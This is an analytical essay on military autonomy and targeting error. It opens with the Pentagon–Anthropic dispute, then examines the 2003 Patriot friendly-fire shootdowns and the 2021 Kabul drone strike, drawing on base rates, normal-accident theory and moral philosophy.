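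Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, was the first senior official to reply. He called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to personally control the military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk. By October, Anthropic had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

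NSPM-11, Trump's national security AI memo, requires AI adopted by the armed forces to be reliable, robust and controllable, and makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable for using it lawfully. It also orders them to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system American forces depend on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that most observers saw the contract rule as a response to Anthropic.

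The principle behind this is reasonable. An elected government answers for its wars, and voters gave no supplier the power to switch off a weapon in the middle of one. But the principle only settles who decides whether a system is reliable enough, and the system may still be unreliable. Permitting "any lawful use" still requires judging reliability, because under Article 51(4) a weapon's lawfulness depends partly on whether its user can direct it at a military target. If Amodei was right about the models of early 2026, some of the uses he refused to permit might have been unlawful anyway.

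His claim was also limited to frontier models, which are large general-purpose systems that many autonomous weapons don't use. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, was finding and attacking radars in the early 1990s, according to Just Security. A reviewer could, without contradiction, approve a weapon that follows a few fixed rules and reject one controlled by the kind of model that runs a chatbot.

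In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Bloomberg's report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also described a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had approved in April without announcing it. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

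## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: a tested system meets conditions its rules did not fit

Patriot, which the US Army has had since 1984, is an air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. It can choose and attack targets without its operators' approval. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and, by the Army's count, destroyed them all. They also shot down two aircraft on their own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

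### How a battery comes to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where two soldiers sit at screens. When the radar detects an object, software compares its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria and displays a symbol for what the object appears to be. The symbol might indicate an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Several batteries report to a battalion command centre.

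Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two ways of operating it in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A battery in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon, even with two soldiers watching it. In semi-automatic mode, the same software is closer to decision support.

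The engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in air that friendly aircraft also use. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode's rules were too "brittle" for this, meaning they couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of an interception. The Army used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, was delighted with the results, and came to rely on it.

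The Army had also tested the newest version. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battalion, quotes Brigadier General Howard Bromberg as saying shortly before the invasion that "numerous test shots" had made him comfortable with it. Test shots can show that a missile hits its target, but they are much less useful for estimating how often the software will mistake a friendly aircraft for a target.

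### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March, Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair of aircraft returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The fullest public account of its loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado's pilot began his descent. His flight path now met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw a symbol for one coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide. The track met every criterion and the rules of engagement let them defend themselves against such missiles, so they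 fired. The Tornado was at 17,938 feet when their missile hit it, killing both men aboard instantly.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on teaching them to recognise false alarms. As trained, they accepted the classification, which the IFF check gave them no reason to doubt, and fired promptly under the self-defence rule. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

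The airmen had followed their instructions too. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, the navigator had checked its switches at the right times, and the pilot was keeping to the published speeds and heights for a return to base. In following those procedures, he flew the descent that matched the missile criteria, on a route that planners had drawn up without accounting for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

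The transponder was probably silent because its power supply had failed, and the cockpit might not have displayed the fault. The battery could check for a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic. The ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew was working largely on its own.

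Riggs's Army sources told him that the screen showed a cruise missile. The British board had witness statements from British and American personnel, so its account is the better evidence.

Neither government blamed the crew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew's decision to fire was at least defensible on the evidence they had. The British board found fault with the rules, which it thought were not robust enough to stop a crew from shooting at a friendly aircraft.

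### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They had the batteries leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

Eleven days later, just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission over Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what happened next. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery identified his F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also identified the jet as a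 missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery.

According to Riggs's unnamed sources, soldiers of the second battery, Echo, saw the symbol for a ballistic missile on their screens, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on their own position. It looked more credible than any false track they had seen before. With only seconds left before the predicted impact, an officer at the command centre ordered Echo to bring its launchers to ready. Hawley thinks the officer only wanted to prepare for a launch, and either didn't know or didn't remember that the battery was in automatic mode. In that mode, making the launchers ready was enough to fire them. Echo's crew could have opened a display of the track's speed, which would have shown whether it was flying like an aircraft or a missile, but two interceptors had launched before anyone did. White radioed that he had seen two flashes.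 He tried to evade the interceptors, but had less than ten seconds.

It is still unclear what the radars had detected. Central Command said that the operators had mistaken the plane for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had created a track with no missile behind it, and that the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 when it switched on near the expected target. The question is hard to settle because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Central Command found that matching reports from the batteries had made everyone "increasingly confident". If Hawley is right, those reports were much weaker evidence than they seemed, because two radars affected by the same interference do not provide independent confirmation.

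The pilot flying with White nearly died as well. About 100 miles to the south, the symbol for the other F/A-18 changed from unknown to ballistic missile on Alpha Battery's screens, and the crew received orders to launch. Alpha was further from the supposed threat and had more time, so its officers examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the symbols and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed those tracks were friendly aircraft too.

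Accounts differ on whether the soldiers who shot down White followed the rules. Central Command found that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, though its summary didn't say which ones. It also decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. An Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he failed to end the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight and says that in both shootdowns the crews did as the Army had trained them to do. He may be right about the training even if somebody broke a procedure, but the Tornado shootdown is a clearer example of people causing deaths by following the rules.

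Investigators sometimes blame the person in charge. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified two Navy F/A-18s and shot one down. Task & Purpose reported that investigators called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also said that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

### What the inquiries found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, studied Patriot's performance across the whole war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success, and its explanations of the shootdowns mostly match the British ones.

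| | Ministry of Defence, on the Tornado | Defense Science Board, on Patriot in the war |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were too broad for Iraq | Software and displays suited the conditions poorly |
| Identification equipment | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, and the battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly" |
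| Doctrine | Crews were to engage early, under rules that did too little to protect friendly aircraft | The largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks |
| Training | Crews practised against generic threats, with little on false alarms | Crews learned to trust the software |
| Communications | The battery had no direct link to its headquarters | Air-defence systems shared too little data, so a battery could be "very much alone" |
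| Airspace | Planners did not route aircraft around the batteries, and instructions on flying without IFF were misleading | Aircraft needed safe corridors for their return |

None of this involved machine learning. Engineers had written the criteria, and the Tornado met them, so anyone with the criteria and the aircraft's flight path could have predicted which symbol would appear. The software was predictable in the ICRC's narrow sense, which concerns how a system carries out its task. People failed to predict which aircraft would fly such a path, with a silent transponder, in front of a crew that had no other way to identify it.

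For a time, however, nobody could explain the false tracks. Before the invasion, Riggs watched a battalion commander demand an explanation from a representative of Raytheon, the contractor. Raytheon's trainer on site couldn't make the system reproduce the false tracks for practice. Conventional software connected to enough radars can also be opaque, at least to the people who have to use it at the time.

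### Why most alarms can be false

Patriot engaged ballistic missiles nine times during a campaign in which coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, most of the alarms from an accurate classifier can be false.

As an illustration, suppose that the software labels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile and correctly labels 95 per cent of real missiles. Both rates are invented, and only the ratio comes from the war. For each real missile, the 4,000 friendly flights produce 4 false alarms, while the missile itself produces 0.95 of a true one on average. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

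0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 4,000 × 0.001) = 0.95 ÷ 4.95 ≈ 0.19

About four in five alarms are false. The board rounded its ratio. The unrounded figure, 41,000 divided by nine, is about 4,556, which raises the false share from 81 to 83 per cent. Over the whole war, that would mean 41 false alarms and eight or nine true ones.

As with the captain's software, the error rate among alarms differs from the error rate among everything examined. Even if Patriot's software mislabelled only one friendly flight in 1,000, a missile symbol would not be 99.9 per cent certain to mark a real missile. For half the alarms to be real, the software could mislabel at most about one friendly flight in 4,200.

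The odds were probably worse for the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado. All nine Iraqi weapons that Patriot engaged were ballistic missiles, so the crew had even less reason to trust a symbol for an anti-radiation missile. The British board recommended narrower criteria based on the known threat from Iraq, which would have made the software better match the conditions of that war.

A second check can greatly improve the odds that an alarm is real if it fails independently of the first. Suppose that missiles never answer an IFF signal and that one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to. Ignoring every track that answers would cut the 4 false alarms to 0.2, and about 83 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. If half of all friendly aircraft failed to answer, two alarms in three would still be false. The check may also be unavailable when a crew needs it. According to a May 2003 press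 report reproduced on a memorial page, *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), Patriot wasn't designed to seek an IFF reply from a track it had labelled as a missile, since missiles carry no transponders. The British account shows that the battery did interrogate the Tornado, so if the press report is correct, the limitation may have applied only to ballistic missiles.

Counting flights also understates the opportunities for error, because many radars could observe the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 deployed Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If one in a million observations led to a fatal error, two million would produce two such errors on average, with an 86 per cent chance of at least one. No plausible number of test shots would have revealed an error rate that low.

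A crew can be right to fire even when an alarm is probably false. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 20 soldiers, and a mistaken launch would kill two airmen. If there is a 19 per cent chance that the missile is real and the interceptor always works, holding fire would lead to 3.8 deaths on average and firing would lead to 1.6, so firing is the better choice. The high chance of a false alarm is a much stronger reason to spend the available seconds checking, as Alpha Battery did, than to hold fire. A doctrine of engaging early discourages checking, and it made more sense for a massed missile attack than for a time when many aircraft were returning.

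### Normal accidents

Hawley calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that there is little time to notice a problem and stop it. Sooner or later, small failures will combine in a way nobody foresaw and lead to disaster before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the system's design makes them expected, however rare they are.

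The Tornado shootdown fits the theory well. A power fault, missing codes, delayed radios, broad criteria and a badly placed route were each survivable alone, and the board believed that a working Mode 4 reply would have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's account even better, because a safety measure helped to cause it. Perrow had warned that safety devices add complexity of their own. Commanders had put the launchers on standby to give people time to think, but the system was still in automatic mode, so an order that sounded like a preparation was now an order to fire. The loss of the Tornado also made pilots wary of Patriot. On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot who believed that a Patriot radar had targeted him fired a missile at the radar, which damaged it but hurt nobody.

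Perrow also saw a conflict in how such systems should be run. Their complexity means operators need freedom to question what they see, but their tight coupling means operators also need to respond immediately, as drilled. The Army had chosen drill, and its own board later criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. The crew that spared the second F/A-18 did so by delaying an order to launch.

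### Unforeseen, but not unforeseeable

People had seen most of these failures before. The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor performance of Mode 4 was "not exactly a surprise", because it had occurred in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble with automatic mode, and later operational tests produced some of the same kinds of incident. A Patriot battery in Jordan had experienced false missile tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army document that Riggs cites, nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. In Kuwait, Riggs saw a Raytheon employee burst into a battalion's operations centre, shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They told him that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

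Some of this evidence should be discounted for hindsight, because armies receive many warnings and people remember the ones that came true. Hawley is also reporting the success of his own prediction, though he says a senior technical specialist on the investigation told him the 1992 paper had "predicted everything". The IFF failures are harder to dismiss, since they had happened repeatedly in exercises and the Defense Science Board had no prediction of its own to defend.

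Perrow and his critics can both be right, because they are describing the accident at different levels of detail. Nobody could have foreseen that ZG710's power supply would fail on the night it descended towards a battery that lacked Mode 1 codes. But anyone who knew how often IFF failed, and how crews learned to respond to a missile symbol, could have foreseen that a Patriot battery would sooner or later fire on a friendly aircraft. The people in a position to prevent this did not foresee it.

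How predictable the accident was also depends on who was supposed to predict it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol on a screen, got no reply to their IFF signal, and had been trained to trust the system. The people who set the criteria, designed the training and sent a battery to war before its radios arrived had far more information, and months to consider it. A legal test based on what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected gives different results for the crew and for the Army, and applying it only to the crew makes the accident look much less predictable than it was.

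Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable is harder to test, since almost any accident with several causes can be made to fit it. Some organisations also do dangerous, complicated work under time pressure with few disasters. Hawley cites the management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whose examples of "high-reliability organizations" include aircraft carrier decks and air traffic control. People there stay wary and try to catch small errors before they grow. In Hawley's view, Patriot units did not meet that standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

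The reforms after the war addressed the known faults. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command centres and software that better identifies and correlates objects in the air. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that crews should learn to question the system, and credits the Army with adding this to their training, but he doubts that people can reliably supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. One general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". By 2017 training was still not much longer, and incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

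During the war, the Air Force took a more drastic step. After White's death, it barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for controllers to give that approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No battery fired again. The troops Patriot had been protecting were lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

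## The Kabul drone strike of 2021: a bad result without a finding of illegality

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. The team behind the strike believed the driver was about to attack the airport for ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an engineer who worked for an American food charity. The missile killed him, two other men and seven children.

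People watched Ahmadi for eight hours, interpreted what they saw and decided to kill him. No software had proposed him as a target. Any claim that a machine makes targeting worse or better requires a comparison with human decisions like this one.

### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and at least 170 Afghans at an airport gate. In the 36 hours before the strike, American leaders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, according to General Kenneth McKenzie's briefing for U.S. Central Command (2021). Some of the reports conflicted with the drone footage, but a white Corolla appeared repeatedly in the intelligence. The best lead was a compound that ISIS-K planners were thought to use, and the military watched it that morning with as many as six Reaper drones.

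At 8:52 a white Corolla stopped there, and two men got out and collected a bag. The drones followed the car for the rest of the day as it picked up a passenger, stopped at two offices, took on cargo and dropped people off. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 redacted pages of Central Command's inquiry, which the New York Times sued to obtain. The pages show how analysts interpreted these errands, and the newspaper's reporting in Kabul provides most of the innocent explanations for them.

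| What the analysts saw | How they read it | What Ahmadi was doing |
|---|---|---|
| A stop at a suspect compound | Contact with an ISIS-K cell | Fetching a laptop from his boss's home |
| Men loading the boot with care | Explosives, judging by the handling and size | Taking water home in canisters |
| An "erratic route" | An attempt to avoid cameras | Driving colleagues to and from work |
| A man shutting a gate behind the car | An accomplice at a staging post | Arriving home |

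The compound's role is still in dispute. McKenzie maintained that ISIS-K was using it and that rockets came from there the next day. Khan puts the launch about 200 metres away, and Times journalists identified the vehicle that carried the rockets as a white Toyota.

At 4:51 p.m. Ahmadi backed into the courtyard, about three kilometres from the airport by McKenzie's account and closer than he had been all day. The strike cell, the team in Qatar running the operation, reported two adult men, one in the car and one beside it, and believed that the area was otherwise clear. To protect people it thought might be nearby, it waited until the car was stationary and set the missile to explode inside it. It also expected the courtyard walls to shield pedestrians in the street, but the walls did not protect anyone inside the courtyard. Drone operators watched the courtyard for four to five minutes,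 during which one child was parking the car and others were in it or near it, according to a CNN report carried by WISH-TV.

One witness told the inquiry that new intelligence by then indicated that the airport attack had been put off until the following day. The team worried about losing track of the car, and its commander had the authority to fire. The missile struck at 4:53.

Within 20 minutes of the strike, several officials knew that civilians might have died, and within three hours analysts reviewing the video frame by frame had concluded that three children were dead. But U.S. Central Command publicly announced that day that it had eliminated an imminent threat, and cited "significant secondary explosions" from the vehicle. A later statement conceded that civilians might have died but did not mention the children. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the country's most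 senior officer, called it "righteous". The Pentagon stopped defending the strike on 17 September, as the Associated Press' *Pentagon admits to civilian deaths in Kabul strike* (2021) reported. By then its analysts thought that a propane tank had probably caused the fireball.

### Errors, but no violation

The defense secretary then ordered a second inquiry from outside the chain of command. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, spent 45 days on it and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom were directly involved. His full report is classified. The one-page summary, the Defense Department's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". It finds no violation of law, including the law of war, and describes the use of the rules of engagement as understandable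 given the information available and the threat.

Said found no criminal negligence by any individual either. He called the failure "an aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reported that his team found evidence of a child in the video two minutes before launch, but that he stressed he had had weeks to study it, while the strike cell had only hours. He recommended no discipline. That December the defense secretary accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

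Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to give it too much weight. As an invented example of its effect over eight hours of watching, suppose the stop at the compound meant a one in ten chance that the car carried a bomb, or odds of 1 to 9. Analysts then notice six more things, such as a careful loading and a closing gate, and treat each as twice as likely from a bomber as from anybody else. The odds double six times, to 64 to 9, and the team is 88 per cent sure. But if all six are just as likely from a man giving his colleagues lifts, none of them should have moved the odds. The chance is still one in ten, and more hours of watching would only have made the team more certain.

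The starting figure can also be wrong. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* retells a RAND Corporation scenario in which a commander hunting three officials destroys a white Jeep with a black roof and kills civilians, because he never asked how many cars in the area looked like that. Kabul had many white Corollas like the one hit in the strike.

Critics thought Said had been too lenient with the military. The Intercept (2021) argued that the case exposed how "razor thin" the evidence for a fatal strike often is. This is a criticism of the standard of evidence, and it would hold even if everyone had met that standard. Hina Shamsi, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union who represents the families, said that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see". Amnesty International USA objected that investigators in such cases don't interview witnesses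 or survivors and rarely visit the site, so the military learns little from the investigations.

Said's findings of "confirmation bias" and "no violation" are also in tension. The law expects people to make reasonable use of the information they have, and an analyst who counts neutral evidence as incriminating is not obviously doing that. Said could answer that each person reasonably relied on what colleagues had told them, and that the law does not require people to be free of a bias nearly everyone has. That may be right, but the report is classified, so outsiders can't check how he got from one finding to the other. McKenzie's account doesn't settle the question, because he said both that this was "not a rushed strike" and that the threat left no time to study the pattern of life around the target.

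### Right on whose evidence?

Nobody now disputes that the strike was what Parfit calls fact-relative wrong, meaning wrong given the actual facts. It is harder to say whether it was also evidence-relative wrong, meaning wrong given what the team knew.

Parfit used a mining accident to show that the right decision can differ from the one with the best result, even when the person deciding knows that it will. A hundred miners are trapped by rising water, all in one of two shafts, and the rescuer can't tell which. Closing the first gate saves all hundred if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and closing the second gate does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves ninety wherever they are. With even odds, closing either of the first two gates saves fifty on average, so she should close the third, although she knows that one of the others would save more.

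In Kabul, the closest equivalent to the third gate was to keep following the car. The airport had already stopped admitting evacuees because of the threat, and if the attack really had been postponed to the next day, the team had time. Waiting was risky because a car three kilometres away could reach the perimeter within minutes, and the drones might lose it in traffic. Even so, a team that was fairly sure of its target could have had good reason to wait, because there could still be a large chance that the strike would kill a family.

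People also had different evidence. A CIA drone outside military control was watching the same car, and Khan confirmed that it had observed children, possibly inside the car, moments before impact. The strike cell's commander may have been justified by the evidence he had, while another part of the government had evidence against the strike. The strike can therefore be permissible relative to the commander's evidence but wrong relative to the state's. In the Patriot shootdowns, the crew likewise knew far less than the Army.

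### Whether the victims were wronged

The claim that people who act reasonably do no wrong seems to contradict the claim that Ahmadi and the children were wronged.

Whether the strike cell acted reasonably is contested, as the tension in Said's findings shows. If it did, the first claim, which concerns the quality of the decision, means that nobody deserves blame for making it. The second claim concerns what the dead were entitled to. Ahmadi had done nothing to forfeit his right not to be killed, and other people's beliefs about him, however well founded, could not take it away. Similarly, a traveller who picks up someone else's identical suitcase in good faith is not to blame but still has to give it back.

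If Ahmadi had seen the missile coming and been able to destroy it, nearly everyone would say that he was entitled to do so. That is hard to explain if the team's good reasons had cancelled his right.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman disputes this. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) he argues that what people ought to do depends on the evidence available to them, and that rights do too, since each right corresponds to somebody's duty. If the strike was permissible on the evidence available, then Ahmadi had no right against it, and his death was a terrible misfortune but did not wrong him. This view avoids rights that nobody could have known how to respect, but it makes the apology and any compensation puzzling. People apologise for misfortunes they cause, but they don't usually think they owe anything for them unless the other person had a claim.

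The US government seemed unsure which view it held. McKenzie spoke of an "obligation" to the families, but the payments under discussion were "ex gratia", meaning a favour rather than a debt. According to Khan, Ahmadi's surviving relatives had received no money by January 2023. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reported that the government had also promised to help 144 people, only 11 of whom had reached the United States by August 2022, according to a lawyer for the family.

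### Moral luck

If the same team had made the same weak inferences but happened to follow the white Toyota that carried the rockets, its members would probably have received medals.

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem in two 1976 papers, both called *Moral Luck*. Nagel started with the common belief that people are to blame only for what they control. He described a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop in time, he blames himself terribly and others blame him too, but if no child appears, hardly anyone minds that he was just as careless. Nagel thought that the belief about control and the habit of blaming people for results both go too deep for us to give up either.

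A commander or an inspector should judge the strike cell's decision without regard to luck. The inferences were equally weak whichever Toyota was in the courtyard, and an armed force that punishes people only when such inferences turn out wrong will leave the habit of relying on them in place. Milley's description of the strike as "righteous" shows how easily people stop examining a decision once they presume it succeeded. Luck also helps determine which strikes get examined. This one happened in a capital city with reporters nearby, and a Times investigation published on 10 September found no evidence of explosives in the car.

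A driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander doesn't, and people would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. One would hope that a blameless member of the team would feel it too, but it doesn't compensate the victims' families or replace finding out whether the person really was blameless.

### How much risk a killing may carry

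Philosophers of war long wrote as if soldiers knew who was innocent, and Seth Lazar has done much to change that. In *Sparing Civilians* (2015) he argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, at the time, that the victim was innocent. He uses this to help explain why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, even for people who think many soldiers are innocent too, since someone who shoots at civilians runs a greater risk of killing an innocent person.

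The risk of killing a harmless person seems to affect more than how much to blame the killer. Someone whose killers went ahead knowing that he was quite likely harmless seems to have a stronger complaint than someone who dies because of a freak error, although both are equally dead. On Lazar's view, the children in the courtyard have a stronger complaint than the strike cell's report of two men would suggest, since anyone who thought about a walled house in a city in the late afternoon would have expected a family to be there.

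In *In Dubious Battle* (2018) Lazar also defends weighing possible wrongs by their probability, which makes the strike cell's problem possible to calculate, at least crudely. The following numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance that the car holds a bomb which would kill 100 people, and let killing an innocent person be ten times as bad as failing to save one. If the only people present are two men, who are attackers if there is a bomb and innocent if there isn't, the strike is justified when

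100p > 10 × 2(1 − p)

which means that *p* must exceed about 17 per cent. Now add the eight others who were really there. They are innocent whether or not there is a bomb, so the condition becomes

100p > 10 × [8 + 2(1 − p)]

and *p* must exceed 83 per cent. Missing eight people moved the required certainty from about one in six to five in six. If continued surveillance would have stopped half of such bombings anyway, the benefit falls to 50p and the strike is never justified, even with a bomb in the car for certain.

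Other weights would give other thresholds, and some philosophers reject giving a right a numerical weight at all. But the headcount matters a great deal under any plausible weights, and the team's worst error was in the headcount.

### How good the estimates are

When a formal estimate shows that a strike would probably harm civilians, staff can reduce the harm by changing the fuse, the angle or the time of the strike. The method assumes that somebody has identified the target correctly.

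By the military's own figures, the procedure works well. The law professor Gregory McNeal reported in *Targeted Killing and Accountability* (2014) that fewer than 1 per cent of pre-planned strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan that followed it had harmed civilians. When civilians were harmed, the cause was misidentification in 70 per cent of cases and weapon malfunction in 22 per cent. A commander had knowingly accepted the harm in only 8 per cent. The estimate therefore deals directly with the smallest category. The Kabul strike was a case of misidentification, although as a hurried self-defence strike it would not have counted as pre-planned.

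For *The Uncounted* (2017), the reporters Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 strikes by the American-led coalition in three areas of northern Iraq. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate of one in 157 implied by the coalition's published figures. Given the sample size, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 12 and 28 per cent, but even 12 per cent is some 19 times the official rate. However, the areas were not chosen at random, and strikes in towns kill more civilians than strikes in the desert, so the ratio for the whole campaign was probably smaller.

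Khan then obtained more than 5,400 pages of Pentagon records on the air war, according to the Reporters Committee (2022), which handled the lawsuit. They included about 1,300 assessments of reported civilian casualties, of which the military had accepted 216 as credible. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) presented the results, and several of the cases resemble Kabul. In Ramadi in 2015, Americans struck a building after seeing a man drag a heavy object, which was in fact a child, into a fighting position. In Mosul in 2017, they hit a supposed car bomb that turned out to be a family fleeing the fighting. A Central Command spokesman replied that "even with the best technology in the world, mistakes do happen", and that the military investigates each credible report.

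The totals are just as disputed. The coalition acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths in its campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a British monitoring group, estimated roughly 8,200 to 13,200, about six to nine times as many. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, which can exaggerate or attribute another air force's bombs to the Americans. The coalition relied heavily on its own video and strike logs, which can miss people under a roof. The Defense Department Inspector General (2021) recommended that the coalition's team review every allegation since January 2019 again, which gives some reason to doubt the lower number. Neither side's figures can show how accurate each forecast was, because that would require comparing the forecast for every strike with the results of an investigation on the ground, and nobody has published the data needed to do this.

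### The people who write the rules

The political scientist Neta Crawford argues in *Accountability for Killing* (2013) that if the same mistake keeps happening under rules that permit it, the individual who makes it next may be the wrong person to hold responsible. Some civilian deaths in war are true accidents, while others are deaths that commanders foresee and accept as proportionate. Crawford draws attention to a third group, which she calls systemic collateral damage. Nobody intends these deaths in the particular case, but they follow predictably from a force's rules of engagement, its choice of weapons and its training. Because institutions can foresee these deaths and could prevent many of them, she holds the institutions responsible, along with the politicians who oversee them and, to a lesser degree, the public.

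Crawford's best evidence is that civilian deaths fell when the rules on air strikes were tightened and rose when they were loosened. According to United Nations counts, air strikes by international and Afghan government forces killed 552 civilians in Afghanistan in 2008. In July 2009 the American commander, General Stanley McChrystal, restricted strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. The toll fell to 359 that year and 171 the next, although the war was intensifying. After the United States loosened its rules in 2017, the number rose again, and Crawford later calculated that deaths from international air strikes had increased by 330 per cent between 2016 and 2019. Other things changed over those years, including the number of strikes, though that number is also largely a matter of policy.

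The most serious reply is that foreseeing deaths under a rule doesn't make the rule wrong. Some innocent people will die under any rule for using force, including one that forbids it. A commander who forbade all strikes near houses in August 2021 might have foreseen another bombing at the gate. Legislators who set a speed limit above walking pace know that people will die, but they aren't regarded as killers. On this argument, people who write a rule are at fault only if they could have chosen a better one overall.

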